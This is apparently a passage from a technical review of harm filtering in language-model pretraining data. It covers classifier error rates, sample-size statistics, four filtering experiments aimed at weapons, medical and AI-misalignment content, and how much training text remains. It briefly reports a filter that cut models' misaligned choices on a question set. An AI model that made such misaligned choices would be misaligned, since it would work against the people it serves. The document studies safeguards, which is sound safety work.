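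In a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues had two annotators read 500 sentences. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The researchers chose many of the sentences because automated systems disagreed on them, so a random sample of removals might contain fewer mistakes. The annotators disagreed with each other on 15% of the sentences. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the obscenity list accounted for 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people.

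The quality filters removed far more text but did not target harm. The Wikipedia version removed 15% of sentences but kept more than 90% of those the harm filters had flagged. The OpenWebText version removed 45% of sentences and kept 69% of the flagged ones. Random deletion would have kept 85% and 55%, so flagged sentences were more likely than average to be kept. This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding about toxicity and quality, and it means quality filtering may raise the prevalence of harmful text before the harm filter runs.

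None of these studies measured how common technical knowledge about biological or chemical weapons is. The nearest figure comes from Stranisci and colleagues, who ran Llama Guard, a model that screens chatbot inputs and outputs, on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. It classified at most 0.3% of them under "indiscriminate weapons", and nobody checked how many of those contained anything dangerous. The earlier examples assume a prevalence of 0.1%, but the true figure for such knowledge could be far lower.

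### Correcting a flag rate for errors

A flag rate is the removed share from the earlier formula, s = hπ + f(1 − π). Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test:

π = (s − f) / (h − f)

In the ten-trillion-token example, prevalence was 0.1%, and the filter had a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so it would flag 1.094% of the corpus. A developer who knows both error rates can calculate the prevalence from the flagged share as (0.01094 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.001, but slight errors in those rates may make the result wrong.

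| Assumed false-positive rate | Assumed recall | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 95% | 0.10% |
| 1.0% | 80% | 0.12% |
| 0.9% | 95% | 0.21% |
| 1.1% | 95% | −0.01% |

A large error in the assumed recall hardly changes the estimate, but an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate f either doubles it or makes it negative. This is because the estimator subtracts f from the flag rate, which consists mostly of false positives whenever f is larger than π, and almost entirely of them here.

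Mendu and colleagues' figures show the same problem with real data. If each toxic label in their hand-labelled set belongs to a separate page, 167 of the 491 pages are toxic, and the prompt's precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 6%. Using that rate in the estimator with Common Crawl's flag rate of 4.1% gives an impossible prevalence of about −3%. The hand-labelled pages were much harder to classify than ordinary ones, so the 6% rate doesn't apply to the web as a whole.

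Nobody knows the filter's false-positive rate on Common Crawl. At the measured recall of 79%, a false-positive rate of 1% would mean that 4.0% of pages are toxic, while a rate of 3% would mean 1.4%. The 4.1% flag rate alone shows only that the true share is at most 5.2% (0.041/0.79).

Checking the flagged text directly works better. The harmful text that a filter flags makes up s × precision of the corpus, and dividing by recall adds back what the filter missed:

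π = s × precision / h

In the ten-trillion-token example, about 87 of every 1,000 flagged documents are harmful. A developer who reads 1,000 random flagged documents can therefore estimate precision to within about 20%, and prevalence equally well if recall is known. To reach the same accuracy with the Rogan-Gladen estimator, the developer would have to measure f on about a million benign documents. The flagged sample also gives a good estimate of f, which equals s × (1 − precision) / (1 − π).

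### How many benign documents a test needs

Sometimes a developer only needs to show that a filter's false-positive rate, f, is below some limit. The chance that the filter flags none of n benign documents is (1 − f)^n, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/f. So if a test on n benign documents produces no false alarms, the developer can be 95% confident that f is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

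| Limit to establish | Benign documents, no false alarms | Benign documents, two false alarms | Benign documents to measure f within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 630 | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,300 | 96,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 63,000 | 960,000 |

The smallest test is risky for the developer because an adequate filter can fail it. A filter with an actual false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 benign documents without a false alarm.

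Mendu and colleagues' hand-labelled set had roughly 320 benign pages, so even a perfect score on it would have shown only that f was below about 0.9%. As calculated earlier, f must be below 0.095% for a filter to remove more harmful than benign text. Showing that it is takes at least 3,200 benign documents.

When harmful text is rare, a random sample of the corpus is almost entirely benign, so a developer can estimate the false alarm rate by running the filter on 30,000 random documents and reading only the few it flags. A second reader can then check every apparent false alarm. Without that check, labelling mistakes could outnumber the real false alarms when the error rate is as low as 0.01%. The documents also have to be independent, because a thousand near-copies of one page template provide little more evidence than a single document.

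### Finding the harmful text a filter missed

Recall is harder to measure because someone has to read documents the filter did not flag to find the harmful ones it missed. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample needs about 100,000 documents to include 100 harmful ones, and at 0.01% it needs about a million. If the filter catches 95 of those 100, its true recall could still be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

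Sampling by score still leaves recall very uncertain unless the sample is large. In the invented score distribution from the previous section, a threshold of 0.5 removes 9.5 billion harmful tokens and misses 0.5 billion. Suppose someone reads 1,000 documents that scored between 0.3 and 0.5 and another 1,000 that scored below 0.3, all of equal length. They would most likely find nothing harmful. But the lowest band contains nine trillion tokens, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% for the harmful share, or 27 billion tokens. The result is therefore compatible with a recall of only about 25%, although the true figure is 95%. Lowering the limit for that band to 0.5 billion tokens would require reading about 54,000 documents from it.

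Harmful examples that developers collect on purpose, with search terms, expert knowledge or another scorer, tend to be easy to detect. Mendu and colleagues' over-inclusive prompt caught every one of about 200 pages that they had found through search engines. By the rule of three, it misses at most 1.5% of pages like those. But a page that turns up in a search for a harmful topic usually states its subject plainly, so the result is weak evidence of whether the prompt would catch a dangerous passage deep inside a long article. Mendu and colleagues then used the same prompt to select candidates for the hand-labelled set. Most harmful pages that the prompt missed were therefore left out of that set and could not lower the 79% recall.

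Searching in several different ways reduces this bias. Profanity-check and Dolma's classifier agree so little that each would probably find harmful sentences the other misses. A developer could label everything that either one flags and measure a new filter against the combined set. That set would still lack harmful text that every method misses, so the measured recall would probably be too high, and a prevalence estimate that divides by it would then be too low.

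## What published filters removed and how they replaced it

Labelled samples can show how often a filter makes mistakes, but to measure how those mistakes affect a model, a team has to train one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then compare them. Four recent experiments did this. Two of the filters targeted knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, one targeted medicine as a harmless substitute for such knowledge, and one targeted discussion of AI. All four teams gave the filtered and unfiltered models the same amount of training text, so each had to replace what its filter removed.

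### How much text the filters removed

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters in two stages. The first used 500 billion tokens of web text. The second used 50 billion tokens, half from the web and half from research papers, Wikipedia, and questions and instructions paired with answers.

Their strong filter used only the word list. It removed 8.42% of first-stage documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of final-stage documents. Their weak filter treated the first stage the same way, but in the final stage it removed a flagged document only if the classifier also scored it above 0.0105, which lowered the share of documents removed in that stage to 4.96%. Their mildest filter used the classifier in both stages with a threshold of 0.5 and removed only 0.94% of first-stage documents. At that threshold, the classifier cleared almost nine in ten of the first-stage documents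 that the word list had flagged.

The classifier's score is an estimated probability that a text contains hazardous knowledge. A threshold of 0.0105 therefore removes even text that the classifier rates as almost 99% likely to be harmless. O'Brien and colleagues settled on this value and did little further tuning, preferring to remove too much rather than miss hazardous text. They did not measure precision or recall on the training corpus itself, because labelling enough of it would have been too hard.

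O'Brien and colleagues looked at random samples of what the weak filter removed from the final stage. Some documents were close to the target, such as a review of infections as a possible cause of Crohn's disease. Others were a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia page about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. They conclude that their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

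Tice and colleagues also used a word list, in two steps. One step matched general discussion of AI, and the other matched negative mentions of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.30% of the text for the first training stage and 7.88% of the text for a shorter second stage.

The largest known cut is the one in *DETER*, whose filter removed a fixed 20% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, as described earlier.

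Chen and colleagues do not report how much text their filter removed at its threshold of 0.939, so another developer can't judge how much a similar filter would remove.

### False positives among biology papers and across the web

O'Brien and colleagues give no false-positive rate for their word list, but their test results imply one. Their first test set, which contained no ordinary web pages, had 9,782 documents with the targeted knowledge and 12,884 without it. The word list had a recall of 98.02% and a precision of 58.28% on this set, so:

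- hazardous documents flagged: 0.9802 × 9,782 ≈ 9,588
- all documents flagged: 9,588 / 0.5828 ≈ 16,452
- benign documents flagged: 16,452 − 9,588 = 6,864
- false-positive rate: 6,864 / 12,884 ≈ 53%

Most of those benign documents were general biology papers or rewritten versions of them. The word list therefore removes about half of the general biology text it screens. The rate for benign virology is probably higher, because the people who assembled the biology papers had already excluded those that matched biosecurity keywords.

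The word list flagged only 8.42% of all first-stage documents, so its false-positive rate on the web must be far below 53%. The rate would be 8.42% if the corpus contained nothing hazardous, and lower if some of the flagged documents were hazardous. The rate is higher on biology papers because they are full of technical terms from the list, while most web pages contain none.

### What took the place of the removed text

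Chen and colleagues replaced the removed text with unseen text. They filtered a larger pool of documents, then drew a training set from it as large as the unfiltered one. If a filter removes a share s of the pool, the pool has to be 1/(1 − s) times the size of the training set, or about 11% larger for a filter that removes 10%.

Like Tice and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the text they had kept, training their filtered models for slightly more than one epoch. If the flagged documents were of average length, removing 8.42% of all documents would require about 1.09 epochs to make up the lost text. The true figure may be a little higher, since longer documents are more likely to contain two listed terms and be flagged.

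For the weak filter, O'Brien and colleagues chose replacements more carefully in the final stage. They used documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared. These are technical texts close in subject to the target material, so using them kept the share of scientific text roughly the same, whereas random replacements would have swapped some of the lost biology for unrelated text such as sport and recipes.

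*DETER* trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so its largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed about 21 billion tokens. The filter removed a fifth of FineWeb-Edu, which contains more than a trillion tokens, so far more text remained than any of the models needed.

Refilling also changes the mix of subjects. If a filter removes 20% of the tokens and the developer restores the original total, every subject the filter left alone gets 25% more training tokens (1/0.8 = 1.25). This gives the filtered model an advantage on those subjects, which can hide small losses elsewhere.

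### Effect on the targeted knowledge

Both weapons experiments used WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions test background knowledge that is fairly safe to publish, as a proxy for knowledge of more dangerous details. With four options per question, guessing gives a score of 25%.

A model can do better than guessing without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, so they dropped the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the other options, and counted the most probable answer as its choice.

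The table shows results for the four filter combinations tested, all with a classifier threshold of 0.0105. MMLU is a general exam in 57 subjects, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The final column shows the average score on MMLU, LAMBADA and two tests of common sense.

| First-stage filter | Final-stage filter | WMDP, options shown | WMDP, options hidden | MMLU | LAMBADA | General average |
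|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Word list | Word list (strong filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 51.8% | 57.4% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 48.9% | 56.2% |

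The unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance when the options were shown, and the weak-filter model scored 9 points above. With the options hidden, all four filtered models scored close to chance. After O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models further on 305 million tokens of papers about the targeted biology, their scores were still below those of the original unfiltered model. But when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one.

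Chen and colleagues' filter lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to chance. Because their unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, the result is weak evidence of how the filter would perform on a stronger, more knowledgeable model.

*DETER* measured the loss on each token of the correct answer to medical questions. Filtering raised this loss by 1.24 to 1.39, depending on model size, so the average probability of a correct token fell by more than 70%. But the protection looked weak by another measure, because the largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens of further training on papers from PubMed, a medical database, to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model did.

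These results are compatible with the durability that O'Brien and colleagues found. When the filtered models at the three smaller sizes had caught up with the unfiltered models on PubMed text, their loss on medical exam answers was still 1.3 to 1.5 higher. They had probably learned the vocabulary and style of medical papers without most of the facts.

Toxicity filters have an older and more mixed record. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues compared models trained with different toxicity thresholds and found that stricter filtering reduced toxic output but also lowered scores on standard tests. O'Brien and colleagues later attacked models that another team had trained on text filtered for harmful content. These models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from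 a small set of documents. A model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from many other sources, because it requires no precise knowledge.

Tice and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation, because their filter did change a tendency. Besides the drop reported earlier, it cut misaligned choices from 40% to 22% on a second set of questions. But the synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems worked better on both sets without any filtering. Combining them with the filter, which removed 46.5 billion tokens, gave results similar to the documents alone.

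### Effect on neighbouring subjects and general ability

O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter lowered the average score on general benchmarks by half a point, and the weak filter raised it by almost two. Nearly all of that gain came from LAMBADA, where the weak-filter model scored seven points higher than the unfiltered one. Without LAMBADA, the two models' averages are within 0.2 points of each other. LAMBADA tests whether a model can finish passages of fiction, and removing biology text is unlikely to help with that, so the jump more likely comes from chance differences between training runs or from the change in the text mix.

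Filtering the final stage seems to lower MMLU scores more than filtering the first. The two models whose final-stage data was filtered with the word list alone both scored 43.2%, while the two with the classifier added at that stage scored 43.9% and 44.8%. The final stage has a tenth as many tokens as the first, but it contains a much higher proportion of research papers, and the word list removed almost twice as many documents from it as the two-step filter did. The score gaps are small and each setup had only one model, so they could be noise. The better refill in the weak filter's final stage may also have helped.

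These averages are a poor measure of biology knowledge, because two of the four tests cover common sense and a third covers reading. O'Brien and colleagues scored high-school and college biology separately, and left virology and medical genetics out of that score because both overlap with WMDP. Their statement that filtering caused "no apparent net degradation" applies only to abilities outside biology.

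Chen and colleagues tested the effect on neighbouring subjects more directly, using their filters at several thresholds. Filtering too aggressively mainly lowered scores in natural science, which they measured with MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. At a threshold of 0.939, neither the natural science score nor any other score on harmless tasks fell significantly. But they chose that threshold after testing a range on the same questions, so new questions might show a slightly larger drop.

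*DETER* shows the clearest damage to a neighbouring subject. After its filter removed 20% of the tokens, the loss on correct answers to biology questions rose by 0.30 to 0.49, cutting the average probability of a correct token by roughly a quarter to two fifths. For subjects further from medicine, the loss changed by between −0.10 and +0.03.

On ordinary text, biology did even worse relative to medicine. In the smallest model, filtering raised the loss on abstracts from bioRxiv, a site for biology preprints, about 1.3 times as much as it raised the loss on PubMed papers, even though the filter was aimed at medicine. This may be because the filter's precision was 45%, so more than half of the documents it removed were not medical, and many of those were probably biology.

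Meanwhile, the loss on general text fell by 0.02 to 0.03, so the filtered models did slightly better than the unfiltered ones. *DETER* measures this loss only on documents that would pass the filter, and the filtered models had trained entirely on such documents. This improvement is expected, since they trained 25% more on the remaining subjects. Removing a fifth of the corpus therefore didn't hurt performance on those subjects when there was plenty of text to replace what was removed.

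### What equal token budgets hide

Removing benign text can hurt a model in two ways. The model can't learn what those documents contained, and the developer has fewer unique tokens for the rest of the training run. All four experiments restored the token count, so their results mostly show the effect of the lost content.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the shortage of tokens had no downside because a larger pool of text supplied replacements. A developer that has already put all of its good text into the training set has no such pool, and must repeat text, add worse text or train for less time. The scores from an equal-budget experiment don't reflect the drawbacks of these options.

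O'Brien and colleagues and Tice and colleagues did repeat text, but very little. Their unfiltered runs used each document about once, and filtering raised the average to around 1.1 times. The same filter could hurt performance more in a run that already repeats its text several times, since repeated tokens improve a model less than new ones. The token budgets in these experiments were also small by current standards, which makes spare text much easier to find. O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion tokens in total and *DETER* used at most 21 billion, while the models in *Olmo 3* trained on more than five trillion.

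The main comparisons in the four experiments omit two models that would separate the effects. The first would train on the filtered text without any refill, and so on fewer tokens than the unfiltered model. Comparing those two would show the combined effect of losing content and losing tokens. For the second, the developer would remove the same share of documents at random and refill the corpus in the same way. Any difference between this model and the filtered and refilled one would come from which documents the filter removed.

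### Is removing too little the bigger problem?

O'Brien and colleagues' word list removed about a tenth of the training data with little effect on most benchmarks. In a blog post about their work, they say this moved them towards the intuition that "underfiltering is a more common concern than overfiltering".

*DETER* supports choosing a low threshold when a developer has spare text to replace the benign documents it removes and missing a harmful document would do a lot of damage. Its 20% cut left almost no medical documents for the model to learn from, and the model did no worse on general text.

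O'Brien and colleagues' results give little sign that their extra removals achieved anything. Two of their models had the same final-stage filter and differed only in the first stage. One first-stage filter removed every document the word list flagged, and the other removed only the flagged documents that the classifier scored above 0.0105. The average of the two WMDP scores was 30.4% for the first model and 30.5% for the second. Models seem to learn almost nothing that WMDP tests from the documents that only the first filter removed, so removing them had almost no benefit in that experiment, though it also had little downside.

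The mildest filter would be a better test of whether removing too little is a real danger, because it removed only a ninth as many first-stage documents as the word list. O'Brien and colleagues released a model trained with this filter but did not test that model. If the model's WMDP scores were close to those of the other filtered models, a developer could get nearly the same protection while losing less than 1% of first-stage documents. If its scores were much higher, the case for aggressive filtering would be stronger.

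The view also depends on having spare text, as every one of these experiments did. They did not measure how removing 8% of the corpus would affect a model whose developer is short of text. Even with spare text, the general benchmarks would not show how much filtering hurts a model intended for biology or chemistry.

Filtering removes more useful material than the false positives alone suggest, because much of the target is dual-use science, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful applications. O'Brien and colleagues modelled the documents they treated as hazardous on 24,453 published biomedical papers, and WMDP's topics include the viral vectors that researchers use to deliver gene therapy. A filter with perfect precision would still remove research that doctors and vaccine developers need. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they adopted WMDP as the target without trying to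 draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable knowledge. Chen and colleagues call it an open question how precisely filtering can target harmful information, since general scientific ability helps both legitimate and malicious users.

As a partial answer, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that controls access to its model could connect it to a database of dual-use papers for trusted users only, since filtered models can still use information in a prompt. This would restore many of the facts, although filtered models given the right passage still did slightly worse than the unfiltered model. It would not work for a model that anyone can download, because users could supply the papers themselves. A database would also help little where the model lacks the background to know what to look up or how to interpret it. Developers who want a model for scientific work therefore have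 reason to keep the threshold higher than these general benchmark results suggest, or to put more effort into distinguishing hazardous biology from the rest.

### The four experiments compared

Arrows run from the unfiltered model to the filtered one, and WMDP scores for O'Brien and colleagues are those with the options shown.

| Experiment | Scorer and threshold | Share removed | Replacement text | Effect on target | Effect on other subjects |
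|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter | Word list, at least two terms | 8.42% of first-stage and 9.36% of final-stage documents | Repeats of kept text | WMDP 43.0% → 35.4% | MMLU 44.9% → 43.2% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, weak filter | Word list, plus classifier at 0.0105 in the final stage | 8.42% and 4.96% of documents | Repeats, then technical documents that the classifier cleared | WMDP 43.0% → 34.0% | MMLU 44.9% → 44.8% |
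| O'Brien and colleagues, mildest filter | Word list, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% and 2.02% of documents | Repeats of kept text | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | Small fine-tuned model, 0.939 | Not given | Unseen text from a larger pool | WMDP 33.7% → 30.8% | No significant drop; natural science suffers most under stricter filtering |
| Tice and colleagues | Two-step word list | 9.30% of first-stage text | Random repeats of kept text | Misaligned choices 45% → 31% | Basic knowledge about AI kept by design |
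| *DETER* | Classifier, highest scores first | 20% of tokens | Other documents from the same corpus | Loss on medical answers up 1.24 to 1.39 | Loss on biology answers up 0.30 to 0.49; loss on general text down 0.02 to 0.03 |

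## How much high-quality text is left to train on

A developer can easily replace benign text that a harm filter removes if suitable text is left over. Common Crawl contains far more text than published training runs have used, but much of it is spam, page menus or copies of other pages. Only the small part that passes the quality filters can serve as a replacement.

### From the crawl to a training set

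*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) provides the largest public pool of raw text, with 240 trillion tokens in 200 billion documents extracted from all Common Crawl data collected before 2023. Li and colleagues filtered the pool with simple rules, removed duplicates, and scored the remaining documents with a small classifier trained to recognise text that resembled answers to instructions or popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They kept the top-scoring 10% of documents as the training set DCLM-baseline, which has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool.

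The 10% cutoff was chosen after tests of looser ones on models with 6.9 billion parameters. On an average of 22 tests, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100, the model trained on the top 10% scored 41.0, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%.

*DataComp-LM* is a contest in which researchers compete to build the best training set, and at every model size it provides about 57 raw tokens for each token of training. A filter that keeps 1.6% of the raw text therefore leaves almost enough for a single pass. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens. To be equally selective at that budget, a developer would need about 850 trillion raw tokens, three and a half times the whole DataComp-LM pool. With less, the developer has to loosen the quality filter, repeat text or find another source.

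Loosening the quality filter may make up for a harm filter's mistakes with little loss in performance. If a harm filter removes a tenth of the top 10% of documents, the developer can restore the original number by keeping roughly the top 11%. In Li and colleagues' test, keeping the top 15% lowered the score by 1.2 points, so keeping 11% might lower it by a few tenths of a point. However, the replacements would mostly be ordinary web pages and would not make up for lost biology text.

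### How successive filters multiply

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) gives token counts for each stage of a similar pipeline. That pipeline started with 96 Common Crawl snapshots of the web, taken over about a decade.

| Stage | Tokens left | Share of previous stage kept |
|---|---|---|
| After rules for language, adult sites, quality and repetition | 36 trillion | – |
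| After deduplication within each snapshot | 20 trillion | 56% |
| After further quality rules (FineWeb) | 15 trillion | 75% |
| After the educational classifier (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion | 9% |

FineWeb-Edu holds just under 4% (0.56 × 0.75 × 0.09) of the text that passed the first rules. Multiplying the shares this way works only if each one is measured on the text that survived the previous stage. Three of the later rules removed 10.1%, 12.5% and 3.7% of tokens when tested separately. Together they removed about 22%, less than the sum of 26%, because some documents broke more than one rule.

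A harm filter's apparent losses depend heavily on where it runs. Suppose it wrongly removes 1% of benign text. Run on the 36 trillion tokens of the raw crawl, it would remove about 360 billion benign tokens, but later filters would have discarded most of those anyway. If its mistakes are spread evenly, only about 13 billion of those tokens would have reached FineWeb-Edu. A developer who counts everything removed from the raw crawl will therefore greatly overestimate how much training text they lost to the harm filter.

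The false positives probably aren't spread evenly. Mendu and colleagues found that near-domain text is more common in FineWeb than in the raw crawl, so the false-positive rate may be higher on the final training set. The developer should measure the rate on text that has passed the quality filters, even if the harm filter runs before them.

FineWeb's token count also overstates how much distinct text it contains. Penedo and colleagues had 20 trillion tokens left when they removed duplicates within each of the 96 snapshots, but only 4 trillion when they removed them across all snapshots. The larger set therefore held about five copies or near copies of each text on average, collected at different times. If the same ratio holds for FineWeb, its 15 trillion tokens include only about 3 trillion tokens of distinct text, and training on it once already repeats a lot of text.

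Removing those extra copies improved the corpus only a little, since a model trained on a sample of the 4 trillion tokens did little better than one trained on data that still had them. In a snapshot from 2013, the text that remained had more advertisements and lists of keywords than the text that was removed. Good pages probably stay online for years and turn up in later snapshots, so removing every page with a later copy leaves a worse selection of pages in the older snapshots.

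### Estimates of the total supply

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would use up all high-quality text by 2024. In June 2024, the team, from the research group Epoch AI, published a revised forecast that moved the most likely date to 2028.

Villalobos and colleagues first estimated the size of the indexed web, the part that search engines cover. Google's index has about 250 billion pages, each with about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they put the median at 510 trillion and the 95% interval at 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

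Epoch AI adjusted its estimate of the text stock in two ways. Drawing on earlier filtering experiments, it judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making models much worse. It also counted repeated passes, because a model can learn something from seeing a text again, and it says this raised the estimate by a factor of two to five. The result is an "effective stock" of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

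Much of that stock is repeated text. With middle values for both adjustments, 510 trillion tokens shrink to about 100 trillion usable ones, each counted about three times. A developer calculating unique tokens should use the 100 trillion figure.

Villalobos and colleagues predicted when the stock would run out by comparing it with the size of training sets. The largest had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and sizes had been growing about 2.4 times a year. At that rate, the largest would reach 58 trillion tokens in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028. The published forecast, which also allows for limits on computing power, gives an 80% chance that developers will use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. They would use it up sooner if they trained smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla rule suggests, and in 2027 if they used five times as many tokens per parameter.

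At this growth rate, the date when text runs out depends little on the size of the stock. Doubling the supply would delay exhaustion by less than ten months, and a harm filter that removed 10% of all usable text would bring it forward by about six weeks. Harm filtering therefore makes little difference to when the industry runs out of text, though it may still matter to a developer with a fixed collection.

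The 2022 forecast was wrong mainly because it defined good text too narrowly. It assumed that about half of a high-quality dataset had to come from books, scientific papers and similar sources, which limited the supply to about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than these sources, and that models could train on the same text several times with little loss in performance. The revised forecast could be wrong for similar reasons, since better filters or training methods would again change how much text is usable.

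Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, is less pessimistic about the consequences of running out. It estimates that training sets have recently grown by a factor of 2.7 a year and projects that public text and other data, such as images, will be enough for at least a few more years. According to the report, human-written text might run out by 2030, but data in general will not, because developers can use computing power to generate more. The report revises the expected consequences of running out more than the estimate of the stock. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, September 2026) still cites the 2024 forecast when it states that pretraining increasingly repeats data.

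### How much text developers use

In 2024, Li and colleagues compared models with seven or eight billion parameters. Falcon's training used 1 trillion tokens, Llama 2's used 2 trillion, Gemma's used 6 trillion, and Llama 3's used 15 trillion. For the version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, that is almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, or more than 90 times the Chinchilla amount. Supplying 15 trillion tokens from DCLM-baseline would take four passes over the dataset.

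Meta did not release Llama 3's training set, so outsiders can't check how much of it was repeated. The Allen Institute for AI does disclose how much it repeats. For Olmo 3, it made up to seven passes over the best web pages. Common Crawl had enough text to avoid this, but the developers preferred to repeat good pages rather than add worse ones.

OpenAI and Google did not publish the sizes of the training sets for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that models of that class were trained on about 13 trillion tokens, working from the models' estimated training computation and assuming the developers had followed the Chinchilla rule. Li and colleagues had no token count for Mistral 7B. Even a published total would not show whether a developer is short of text, because it does not separate new tokens from repeated ones. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own web crawlers,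 as Penedo and colleagues note, so they may have text that Common Crawl lacks.

Li and colleagues combined DCLM-baseline with public collections of code and mathematics, for a total of 4.1 trillion tokens, and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 2.6 trillion. The model scored 64% on MMLU, close to Llama 3's 66%, with less than a fifth as many training tokens. A harm filter could have removed a tenth of the collection and still left more than a trillion tokens unused. Llama 3's developers would have needed far more text to replace a tenth of theirs.

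### Scarcity by subject

Li and colleagues added only about 0.3 trillion tokens of code and mathematics to 3.8 trillion from the web. Developers often give code and mathematics a larger share of training than their natural share of text because they want models to be good at these subjects. In the final phase of training, Li and colleagues raised mathematics to 30% of the mix. A developer who does this with a larger token budget can run out of mathematical text while most ordinary web pages remain unused.

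The same applies to general biology text. O'Brien and colleagues' word list removes about half of it. If a developer planned to train on a collection of biology papers three times, losing half of the collection would mean training on the rest six times to keep the same amount of biology in the mix. The lost papers might make up less than 1% of the whole corpus, but general web text would not replace them.

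Chai and Xiong found that repeating code hurt model performance more than repeating prose, so a small supply of code is a bigger problem than an equally small supply of books.

Languages with little text online face the same shortage. FineWeb includes only pages that a classifier identifies as English, so its 15 trillion tokens don't help a developer who needs more Welsh or Yoruba. Suppose a language has 5 billion usable tokens and the developer wants it to make up 0.5% of a five-trillion-token run. Even without a harm filter, the run would have to use each token five times. A false-positive rate that hardly matters for English could then be a serious problem, especially if the filter was built for English and makes more mistakes in other languages.

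Quality filters can create shortages too. Penedo and colleagues found that their educational classifier favoured pages about learning, history and politics over pages about business, entertainment or travel. Training on FineWeb-Edu rather than FineWeb raised MMLU scores from 33% to 37% and made models better at predicting Wikipedia and academic text, but worse at predicting text from the broader web. A developer who needs business or travel writing may find it scarce in FineWeb-Edu even though it is plentiful in the crawl.

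### Other sources of text

Developers can get better text from web pages they already have by extracting it again. Common Crawl's ready-made text files contain a lot of menus and other clutter. Li and colleagues extracted the text from the original pages with two better tools and applied the same filtering rules. The average test score of models trained on the text rose from 20.7 with the ready-made files to 24.1 with one tool and 24.5 with the other. Several older corpora, including C4, used the ready-made files, so some of the text that developers once considered poor may be usable after better extraction. The scores don't measure how many more tokens would pass a quality filter.

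Private text is another possible source. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion). Adding all of it to the text on the web would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half, because training sets grow so quickly. Developers are unlikely to get most of it, because using private messages would violate privacy and invite lawsuits, and competing companies control the platforms. Paying people to write new text would be far too expensive at this scale. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

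Specialist text can be worth buying. A publisher's archive of biology papers would add almost nothing to a 15-trillion-token budget, but it could replace a large part of the biology text that a filter removed. Epoch AI expects specialist data to become more valuable as models improve.

Images and video add less training data than their file sizes suggest. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that images are equivalent to about 300 trillion text tokens and video to about 1,350 trillion, which they conclude is not enough to prevent a shortage. Another, more optimistic analysis from Epoch AI suggests that images, video and audio could triple the data available, to between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, including repeated passes. The top of that range is fifty times the bottom, so it offers little help in planning. Unrelated video, such as a football match, would also do little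 to replace missing chemistry papers.

Language models could supply the most text. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day by 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, which Villalobos and colleagues compare to the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl. Training on such text has had mixed results. When researchers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, the text can become more uniform and less realistic, although mixing in human writing reduces the problem. Synthetic data works best where a program can check the answers. AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data. Programs can't check most of the text that harm filters remove by mistake, such as a review of research on infections, in this way.

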